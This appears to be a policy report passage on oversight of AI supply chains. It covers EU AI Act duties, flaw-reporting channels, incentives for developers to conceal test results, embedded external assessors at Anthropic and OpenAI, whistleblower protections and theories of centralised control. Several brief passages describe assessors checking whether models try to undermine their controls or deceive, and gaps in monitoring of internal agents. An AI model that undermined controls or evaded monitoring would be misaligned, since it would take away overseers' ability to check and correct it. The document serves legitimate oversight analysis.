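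A hospital can also become a provider. Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that deployers take on a provider's obligations if they rebrand, substantially modify or repurpose someone else's system for a high-risk use. Suppose the vendor sells the agent for booking check-ups, and the hospital uses it to decide which callers need a nurse. The vendor must then give the hospital technical documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. But it does not have to provide these if it clearly specified that nobody should turn the agent into a high-risk system. Such a statement in the manual could leave the hospital with a provider's duties but without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

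Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, information also passes from the hospital back to the vendor. The hospital must monitor the agent and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think that the agent may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the agent and tell the vendor and the authorities. After a serious incident, the hospital must tell the vendor first.

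Under the wording given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, the vendor must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, rather than only wait for complaints. The data "may be provided by deployers", but neither Article 26 nor this wording specifies what the hospital should routinely send or how often, so the vendor and hospital will have to settle that in their contract.

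| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | Developer | Document the model for vendors | 2 August 2025 |
| 25 | Vendor and its suppliers | Agree in writing on information and access, and help a new provider | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as sorting emergency patients, 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices |
| 26 | Hospital | Monitor, report risks and keep logs | As for Article 25 |
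| 72 | Vendor | Monitor the system after sale | 2 August 2026, though vendors could dispute this |

The start date of the monitoring duty in Article 72 of the Act is debatable because the EU postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but not the duty itself. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, treats the duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for AI in some regulated products. But a vendor could argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor yet. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is not due until 2 September 2027.

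Older systems may be exempt for longer. If the vendor sells the first copy of a system before the relevant date, the high-risk rules will apply to that type of system only after its design changes significantly. This gives vendors a reason to describe a new underlying model as a minor change, although a hospital would want to know about it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

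### Anthropic's contracts and its reporting form

Contracts can require the parties to share information long before 2027. Under Anthropic's terms for schools, the customer must judge whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and where a person should review them, and must warn its users that the outputs may be false or incomplete. The customer must also answer reasonable requests for information that help Anthropic enforce its usage policy. Anthropic's terms for US government buyers include this last duty too.

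According to ConductAtlas's summary of Anthropic's June 2025 commercial terms, Anthropic does not train models on customers' content, gives 30 days' notice of price changes, and can suspend access without liability over a security or compliance problem. If the vendor had built its agent on Claude, a suspension could leave the hospital without an agent, even if another of the vendor's customers had caused the problem.

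The duty to answer questions is mainly a check on misuse, so a hospital that follows the usage policy may have no questions to answer, even if its agent misjudges many urgent callers.

Anthropic also takes reports through a form on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the form with 11 other systems for reporting flaws and incidents. The form has only five required fields and accepts anonymous reports, but it covers vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own systems. Someone who got Claude to reveal another patient's records would clearly have something to report, but a nurse who noticed that the agent misunderstands the word "tightness" might well think the form was not meant for them.

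### What customers can find out

By one measure, companies now publish less information about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.7. Some of the fall may come from new scoring criteria and the addition of companies such as Alibaba and xAI, but most companies scored in both years also did worse.

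The companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. A hospital would need information from this last category to learn how often similar agents miss urgent callers. The companies published many test results, but often with too little detail for others to repeat the tests.

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to businesses, averaged 78 on the index, while a middle group that included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 36. Business customers may demand more information, in which case hospitals have some bargaining power. The index counts only public information, and a large customer may learn more under its contract.

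In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who build such models into software. The two groups relied on the same documents but disagreed about where in them the important facts belonged. Publishers blamed time pressure and technical complexity for gaps in the documentation. Reusers coped by comparing several websites, running their own tests and relying on other users' opinions.

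Publishers favoured tools that would make releasing a model easier, while reusers wanted better documentation and a clearer account of what each model was built from. Only about 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited reusers took part. Most of the publishers who took part released five or fewer models a year, so the results are a better guide to small suppliers than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

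There is less evidence about what deployers report back to developers, and it is not encouraging. Feedback on the Brussels hospital's assistant declined once its use became routine, and the Dutch city with the welfare tool kept no error statistics to send to its contractor.

### How one missed caller gets lost

Suppose the hospital learns that a caller who complained of "tightness" got a routine appointment, and it wants the fault corrected. The agent uses one company's software to turn speech into text, the developer's model to interpret the text, and the vendor's program to make the booking. If the speech software wrote "tiredness", the model's request was reasonable given that text, and the booking program carried it out correctly. Both could pass their suppliers' tests, and the fault would appear only when somebody compared the recording with the transcript.

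The European Commission's *Recital 155* recommends that monitoring after sale cover how a system interacts with other software, where relevant. The vendor is best placed to do this monitoring because Article 25 requires it to have an agreement with each supplier but does not require suppliers to have agreements with one another.

The fault could instead have begun with a new version of the model. Suppose 20 callers a week mention tightness, and the old version sent 18 of them to a nurse while the new one sends nine. The hospital's weekly total of 500 calls to nurses falls by nine, but chance typically moves it by about 22. Even if staff know the past average precisely, they would need about 25 weeks of figures to be reasonably confident that the total had fallen (two standard errors are then 2 × 22/√25, or just under nine). By then, about 225 callers would have missed speaking to a nurse.

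If the hospital were notified of the change, it could find the problem in an afternoon by playing 100 old recordings of such calls to both versions. The code of practice requires the developer to update its documentation, but the vendor still has to notice the update and tell the hospital. A contract could require advance notice and continued access to the old version until the hospital has finished its tests.

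Access to the old version also helps the hospital work out who is at fault. The hospital's own rule for the agent mentioned only chest pain, so staff might add "tightness" and replay the recordings. The table gives invented figures for how many of 100 callers the agent sends to a nurse.

| | Original rule | Rule that includes "tightness" |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 | 98 |
| New model | 45 | 97 |

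The new model caused the sudden drop, but the hospital's rule had a gap that the old model had mostly covered. If staff can test only the new model, they see the figure rise from 45 to 97 when they correct their own rule. They will naturally blame the rule, fix it and tell nobody, so the vendor's other customers, whose rules may have the same gap, won't be warned. The hospital may think it has no duty to warn the vendor, since Article 26 requires a warning about risks that arise when the deployer follows the instructions.

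Confidentiality can stop the hospital from making a report it wants to make. The recording contains a patient's voice and medical details, so the hospital might send the vendor a typed summary of the call instead. If the speech software was at fault, the vendor types "tightness" into the agent, gets the right answer and replies that it cannot reproduce the problem. An employee could re-record the patient's words, but the fault might depend on the patient's accent. It would be safer for the vendor to supply a test that the hospital runs on its own computers, so that the hospital shares only the results. Article 53 also lets the developer protect its own secrets when it documents the model.

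Feedback is most likely to disappear if the agent runs on an open model. Suppose another company adapted the model before the vendor used it. If the hospital, the vendor and that company each pass on half of the faults they learn about, the developer hears of one in eight. The vendor may not know whose model it started from. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models and cites research that found the links between them are often implicit and poorly tracked. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of reusers traced a model's ancestry further back than its immediate parent.

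Open models avoid some of the other problems, because a downloaded copy does not change until the hospital or the vendor replaces it, and the recordings can stay inside the hospital. But this also means that corrections do not arrive automatically. Article 53 exempts the developer of a free and open-source model from documenting it for vendors, unless the model poses systemic risk. The amended Article 25 seems to conflict with this exemption, because its own exemption for open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. A vendor might therefore need a written agreement with a developer that is unaware of the vendor.

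Developers of open models don't always document them well. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 on the transparency index, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models have far more influence, averaged 30. A public list of known faults on each model's download page would be an easy improvement. If a hospital reported a fault there, other vendors could read the report even if the developer never replied.

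### Reports from users and outside researchers

People outside the supply chain also find faults, and they can report what a vendor or hospital would prefer to keep quiet. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one to use. Some posted jailbreaks on social media instead. The large developers' forms differ in what they accept:

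| Form | Scope | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Coordinates with other organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Google | Vulnerabilities | No | 8–9 | Yes |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | No | 4 | Yes |
| OpenAI (content reports) | Safety incidents | No | 6–9 | No |

The forms in the 12 systems had between seven and 53 fields. A long form discourages reporters, but a short one may omit information the developer needs to find the fault. Developers told the researchers they need to know the model, its version, the product through which the user reached it and the user's location. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. If a model has six versions and four routes of access, a report that gives only the name leaves the developer with 24 combinations to check.

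Longpre and colleagues built a system, also called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including the main developers. A few early questions about the type of flaw determine which other questions appear, and only six fields are compulsory. The reporter can send one standard report to several developers and databases, which helps when a jailbreak works on many models. To limit leaks, reporters should be able to withhold the details of a working jailbreak until a recipient asks for them.

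Open channels receive mistaken and duplicate reports, but sorting through them seems manageable. If a developer receives 1,000 reports a month and 900 are useless, sorting those 900 at five minutes each takes 75 hours, about two weeks of one person's time. Deliberate abuse is more serious, because someone with a simple program could submit 100,000 false reports and bury the real ones. Developers could limit how many reports each sender files, but that is difficult when reports are anonymous.

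Only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, which matters to a nurse who fears her employer's reaction. One of them is run by CERT, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws. An intermediary like CERT could pass on the nurse's report without her name, as NASA does for pilots, and could block people who send junk reports.

Patients have the least information. The family of the caller with "tightness" knows the hospital's phone number but not the vendor or the model, and may not realise that the voice on the phone was an AI system. From December 2027, Article 26 will require deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. The family's complaint will still go to the hospital, so its complaints staff need to be able to look up which version of the agent took the call.

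## Checking reports through audits, embedded assessors and whistleblowers

A regulator that relies on a developer's own reports learns mostly what the developer chooses to tell it. Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, points out that outside authorities depend on AI companies' reporting and cooperation for access to their systems, whereas financial auditors and bank supervisors can look inside the organisations they check. This applies more to the American states than to the EU, whose AI Office has powers to investigate. California's officials depend on someone inside the company, or someone it lets in, to notice what a developer's summary omits.

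### When concealment pays

Suppose a test shows that a new model has crossed a threshold in its developer's safety framework, so the developer has to add safeguards before release. It could instead leave the result out of its published summary and release the model on time. Let g be the developer's gain from concealing the result, p the chance of an audit, q the chance that the audit finds the result, and F the penalty. Concealment costs the developer p·q·F on average, so it does not pay if

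p·q·F ≥ g

The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Under SB 53, the penalty F is at most $1 million per violation. The gain from a violation depends on how much revenue the developer would lose to a delay. Suppose the safeguards take 30 days to build and the developer loses 10% of its revenue during that time. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million, about the smallest that must have a framework, would lose roughly $4 million. One with revenue of $20 billion would lose roughly $164 million.

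More frequent audits cannot solve this problem, because even if an audit is certain to happen and certain to find the result (p and q are both 1), the expected penalty is only $1 million, and both companies still profit from concealment. For the larger one, the fine equals the cost of a delay of less than five hours. Concealing a single result might break several rules, but the larger developer would have to commit more than 160 violations before the fines matched its gain.

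Fines could deter concealment in the EU, where the maximum of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for the larger developer. Concealment becomes unprofitable once the chance of detection (p·q) exceeds about 27%, for example if the AI Office audits half of all releases and finds 55% of the concealed results in those it audits. The threshold is about the same for a smaller company because the fine and the gain both grow with revenue.

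The formula describes a developer that cares only about money, but many engineers and executives would refuse to hide a dangerous result whatever it cost. It also leaves out the possibility that the developer has to add the safeguards anyway once someone finds the result, which would reduce the gain from hiding it.

### What reputation changes

A developer caught hiding a test result could lose customers, staff and investors on top of any fine. If these losses come to L, the condition becomes p·q·(F + L) ≥ g. With a 20% chance of an audit and a 50% chance that the audit finds the hidden result, the larger developer would have to stand to lose about $1.6 billion if caught. That is less than 0.2% of a $1 trillion company's value, and a scandal could easily cost shareholders more. Reputation probably deters large developers far more than SB 53's fines do.

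But disclosing a bad result can damage a developer's reputation too. Suppose that disclosure would cost the developer $500 million in lost business, while exposure of a cover-up would cost $2 billion. Concealment would then save $664 million, and disclosure would be cheaper only if the developer expected at least a one-in-three chance of exposure. Concern for reputation therefore encourages disclosure only if the public punishes a cover-up much more severely than the bad news.

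Companies may find it easier to report bad results honestly if an outsider can put those results in context. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. It also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A customer who read both findings would have less reason to panic than one who heard only about the threshold.

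### Audits and government tests

The chance of finding a concealed result depends on what the checker can see. The State of AI describes the security audits that companies commonly request from software suppliers. A professional body sets the criteria, and a licensed accounting firm with no stake in the result does the audit. Other firms review the auditor. The buyer gets a report that lists the scope, period, procedures and any exceptions.

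The yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 are similar, but each developer writes its own criteria in its safety framework, so a developer with lax criteria can still pass.

Government testers can set their own tests, do not need the company's money, and can handle secret information about weapons. But they have usually tested a model close to its release, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A test of the finished model also cannot show whether a company's monitors cover all of its agents, or what staff do when an alarm goes off.

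### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside a developer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators permanent access. Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work.

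IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on risk. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information.

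Removing Anthropic's veto over publication matters even if the company would never have used it, because a reader who sees only the reviews a company has allowed cannot know whether it blocked others. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that allowed Anthropic to block publication. They saw only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions.

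Redactions have already limited what the public learns from the new arrangement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and to list, in general terms, what it could and could not discuss.

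The secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help rivals do the same. But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have drawn a different conclusion from it. Readers have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but a smaller one than being able to check the reasoning themselves.

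### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations, each with its own subject:

- Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- Goodfire will examine what happens inside models during training.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date.
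- Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating.

These arrangements are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a few models, read the models' unedited reasoning and review selected tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should discourage unreasonable refusals.

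Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because outsiders already know least about those models and the summer's breaches happened during internal tests. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings, so the directors could act on a dangerous result, but regulators and other developers might never hear of it.

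Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further restriction, under which Apollo can publish what employees tell the team only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from office rumours, but an engineer's warning may also stay private if the company declines to confirm it and no document supports it. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined.

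Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of the promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI calls the programme a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

| Kind of check | Access | Independence | Right to publish | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
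| Ordinary audit | Records and staff, compared with set criteria | Licensed firm that other firms review | Report usually goes to the client, which can share it | Usually the audited company |
| Government testing | Models, by agreement or under legal powers | No company money, but exposed to political pressure | Government decides and may keep results secret | Taxpayers |
| METR at Anthropic | About the same as the company's own risk team | No company money, but needs Anthropic's permission to stay | Yes, with some redactions | METR's donors and grants |
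| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and records | No fee, but OpenAI approves its staff | Yes, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models | Transluce, with computing paid for by OpenAI |

Giving outside reviewers inside access to an AI company can lead the company to correct problems. METR reported in October 2026 that outside reviewers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and OpenAI has widened that monitoring.

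An embedded assessor makes an audit almost certain and improves the chance of finding a concealed result, but cannot impose a penalty. A finding hurts the company only if the board acts on it, the public learns of it or a regulator takes it up. If the assessor had an explicit right to give a regulator the unredacted report, the regulator could use its powers to act on the findings without trade secrets reaching competitors.

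### Familiarity and payment

Assessors who spend months in a company's offices may come to see its problems as its managers do. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and entirely dependent on Anthropic's permission. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

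METR's November review is some evidence against capture, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold. But the disagreement was mild and would not have stopped a release. A finding that delayed Anthropic by several months would be a better test, and no embedded assessor has yet published one.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work and no donations from AI companies or their employees. By contrast, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of its other embedded evaluator, Accenture, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. An unwelcome finding could therefore put at risk both Accenture's contract and its relationship with a supplier. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better but says neither exists yet.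 Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The best evidence that such arrangements matter comes from factories. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, ran an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but when the researchers had the measurements repeated, they found that 59% did.

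For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

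Developers could copy the central pool by paying into a fund that a regulator or independent board controls. Random assignment would be harder, because very few organisations can assess a frontier model. Rotating assessors would be hard for the same reason. American law makes the lead partner on a listed company's audit step down after five years, but an AI assessor who left after one year might take much of the available expertise with them. OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which at least make it harder for an assessor to negotiate a job while writing the report.

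Rechecking an AI company's safety is harder still, because there is no equivalent of a smoke reading. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, considers evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests important as well as access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make definite safety claims, which assessors try to verify or disprove in public reports. Apollo is following this plan at OpenAI, where one of the claims it will examine is that models have not tried to undermine their controls during internal use.

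In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for audits of this kind. Companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and nobody has a settled method for measuring that risk. An assessor's verdict therefore rests on judgement, and Cotra wants companies to publish the evidence so that other researchers can dispute the verdict and develop standards. The redactions in METR's report show how far companies are from accepting such publication. Where publishing the evidence would help competitors or attackers, a second team of assessors could examine it separately, and both teams could publish their conclusions. If the teams disagreed, readers would know that the evidence was open to interpretation.

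### Employees who report problems

An employee may know about a result that no assessor thought to ask for. Suppose 20 employees know that their company has hidden a test result, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will report it is 64%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1%, the chance of at least one report falls to 18%.

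Combined with the earlier 10% chance that an audit exposes the result, these figures give an overall chance of exposure of 68% or 26%. Deterring the $20 billion developer would then take about $240 million in fines and reputational damage in the first case and $620 million in the second, compared with $1.6 billion if only audits could expose the result. Protecting employees may therefore be a cheaper deterrent than more audits. In practice, colleagues influence one another, and those who own shares in the company would lose money if the result came out.

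SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's rules for developers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists, and can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Contracts cannot forbid these reports. Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

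SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overheard executives discussing a hidden result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not necessarily reports of dangers that break no law. SB 53 also does not protect the nurse who notices that the hospital's agent misjudges urgent calls, because she does not work for the developer.

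The EU's AI Office opened a secure online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. People can submit reports and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people, including contractors and former workers, who report breaches of the AI Act. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel but might struggle to enforce a European right against an American employer.

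Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, it would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports of security flaws and serious dangers even if no one had broken the law. People who lost their jobs could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, seeking reinstatement and double back pay. The act would protect many of the people whom SB 53 does not cover because of their job or state.

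### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

None of the recipients listed in SB 53 is an outside assessor, and a dispute at OpenAI shows why this could matter. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) reports that the company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

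The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the way the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling sensitive information, and a company that cannot rely on its staff to follow the rules may let fewer assessors in. But even if the dismissals were justified, employees who are unsure which conversations with an assessor could get them fired will avoid the awkward ones, which are the ones an assessor most needs.

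A developer could reduce the uncertainty by publishing what employees may tell an assessor, whom they should ask when unsure, and what happens if they make an honest mistake. It could also have someone outside management review any dismissal that involves contact with an assessor. The reviewer could examine the confidential messages and publish only whether the employee had broken a clear rule. Legislators could go further and extend the protections for whistleblowers to employees who talk to assessors working under a formal agreement.

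## The limits of centralised oversight

A single agency could collect every incident report, audit finding and employee's warning about AI, and use them to decide what each developer and deployer must do. Companies would know where to report, and no regulator would have to wait for another. The main arguments against such an agency come from economics and cybernetics (the study of control and communication), and predate frontier AI.

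### Ashby's law

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked how many different problems a controller can handle. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he used "variety" to mean the number of different states something can be in. Variety in bits is the base-2 logarithm of that number, so 1,024 states make 10 bits and 32 states make 5 bits. Ashby's law of requisite variety puts a lower limit on what a controller leaves uncorrected:

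variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Suppose AI systems can go wrong in 1,024 ways and the agency has 32 responses, such as a warning, a fine or an order to withdraw a model. Dividing 1,024 by 32 gives 32, so at least 32 different outcomes remain. The agency therefore cannot always get the one outcome it wants, a system that works safely.

The proof is by counting. Ashby assumed that different disturbances lead to different outcomes when met with the same response. Each response can therefore bring only one disturbance to any given outcome. With 32 responses, at most 32 disturbances can lead to the same outcome, so 1,024 disturbances must produce at least 1,024 ÷ 32 = 32 outcomes.

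*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) applies the law to the design of AI agents and adds a limit on information. A controller cannot make finer corrections than its reporting channel allows. If companies reported faults on a form with 32 categories, an agency with 1,024 possible responses could not use most of them, because it would have to treat all the faults in a category alike. At least 32 outcomes would remain.

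Ashby's assumption often fails in practice. Suspending the hospital's booking agent stops it misplacing urgent calls, whether the cause was a bad update, a hacker or a gap in its rules. This one response deals with hundreds of faults, although patients wait longer on the phone. Ashby's law also covers only the number of outcomes, not how harmful they are, so 31 of the 32 might be harmless. However, the limit applies to a controller that always recognises the disturbance and picks the best response, and a real agency will do worse.

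Ashby's law is an argument against an overseer with too few options, but it does not require many regulators. If 32 specialist regulators each dealt with 32 kinds of fault and had 32 responses designed for them, they could in theory keep every system safe. One large central agency with 32 specialist departments could do the same, provided that the departments could act without asking head office.

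### Hayek's argument

A central overseer with plenty of options may still not know enough to choose between them. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central economic planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships would otherwise sail half empty. A planner cannot get this knowledge from statistics, because statisticians have to treat different cases as the same in order to count them, and the differences may be important.

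A nurse at the hospital may know that older patients from one farming district play down pain and call it "tightness". A national agency won't learn this if it receives only the share of urgent calls the agent missed. The nurse could explain this if somebody asked. But she may also be able to tell from listening to a caller that they are seriously ill without being able to say how she knows, and she cannot put that on a form.

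Local knowledge also matters when organisations apply a correction sent from above. Linford (2026) reports in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* that bank executives and the NSA privately told Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws had caused recent outages. A fix that is right for the software in general can still break one bank's systems in a way that the bank's own engineers might have predicted.

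However, Hayek's remedy, which relied on prices, does not carry over to AI safety. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why. No price rises when an AI model becomes more dangerous. Insurance premiums might eventually signal some of this risk, but for now a hospital left to itself would know about its own callers and nothing about the same fault at fifty other hospitals.

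AI weakens the objection to statistics. An agency no longer has to reduce 10,000 calls to one number, because a language model can read all the transcripts, much as METR and Redwood used OpenAI's models to read the agents' messages in the Hugging Face case. This might reveal the problem with "tightness", but it would miss anything that wasn't recorded. Patients might also object to a national agency reading their calls.

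The strength of Hayek's argument for local control depends on the decision. The same AI model runs in Albany and in Sacramento, so a state official has little local knowledge of it that a federal official lacks. Whether an AI agent should handle urgent calls at one hospital is a much more local decision, and Hayek's reasoning supports leaving it to the hospital and its health regulator. His reasoning would also support leaving decisions about AI models to developers, whose engineers know the models best, if developers had no reason to prefer weaker safeguards.

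### When to let the developer decide

Economists have worked out when it is better to let a biased expert decide and when it is better to overrule one. Suppose the right level of safeguards for a new AI model is θ, on a scale from 0 (the lightest that could be right) to 1 (the heaviest). The developer knows θ, but the agency knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the safeguards end up at level y, the loss to the public is (y − θ)², so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The developer pays for the safeguards, so it would prefer the level θ − b, where b is its bias.

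If the agency delegates the decision, the developer chooses θ − b and the loss is b², which is 0.010 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.090 for a bias of 0.3.

If the agency decides without advice, its best choice is the middle of the scale. The squared error, (0.5 − θ)², then averages 1/12, or about 0.083, over all values of θ.

The agency could also ask the developer for advice and then decide. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that the developer can give only vague advice credibly when its interests differ from the agency's. If the agency believed a precise figure, the developer would report θ − b instead of θ. If the agency added b to correct for this, the developer would subtract more.

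At a bias of 0.1, the developer can credibly convey only whether θ is below or above 0.7. The agency responds by setting the level at the middle of that range, 0.35 or 0.85. A developer whose θ is exactly 0.7 wants a level of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. It prefers 0.35 if its θ is lower and 0.85 if its θ is higher.

Within a range of width w, the average loss is w²/12. Since θ is in the lower range 70% of the time, the overall loss is 0.7 × 0.7²/12 + 0.3 × 0.3²/12, or about 0.031. This is three times the loss under delegation, because the agency loses most of the developer's knowledge in order to avoid a small bias.

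The dividing line between the two ranges is at 0.5 + 2b, where b is the bias. At a bias of 0.3 it would be at 1.1, which is off the scale, so the developer would recommend light safeguards whatever it knew, and the agency would learn nothing. The agency's loss would be 0.083, slightly less than the 0.090 under delegation. Wouter Dessein compared the two arrangements in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) and found that delegation is better unless the bias is large. In this example the losses are equal at a bias of about 0.289, the square root of 1/12.

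The agency can do better still by letting the developer choose any level at or above a minimum, m. The developer then chooses m when θ is below m + b, and θ − b otherwise. The average loss is (m³ + b³)/3 + b²(1 − m − b), which is smallest when m equals b.

| Who decides | Loss at a bias of 0.1 | Loss at a bias of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency, without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Agency, after the developer's advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
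| Developer | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Developer, above the agency's minimum | 0.009 | 0.054 |

Audits can improve either arrangement. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and an audit has a probability p of revealing θ to the agency before it decides. The agency's average loss falls to 0.031(1 − p), which is less than the 0.010 under delegation once p exceeds about 68%. But the agency could instead let the developer decide and use the audit to reverse a bad choice. The loss would then be 0.010(1 − p), so delegation would remain better. This works only if the decision can be undone in time, as with a chatbot that the developer can withdraw but not an open model that thousands of people have downloaded.

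Audits that lead to penalties can also reduce the bias itself. Cutting the bias from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.090 to 0.010 under delegation, and from 0.083 to 0.031 when the agency decides after advice. Delegation goes from slightly worse than deciding after advice to much better. Small fines like California's are unlikely to have this effect on a large developer.

The calculation overstates in some respects how well a real agency would do, since it assumes that officials know the developer's bias and have none of their own. It also treats excessive and weak safeguards as equally harmful. For catastrophic risks, weak safeguards are much worse, which is a reason to set a higher minimum.

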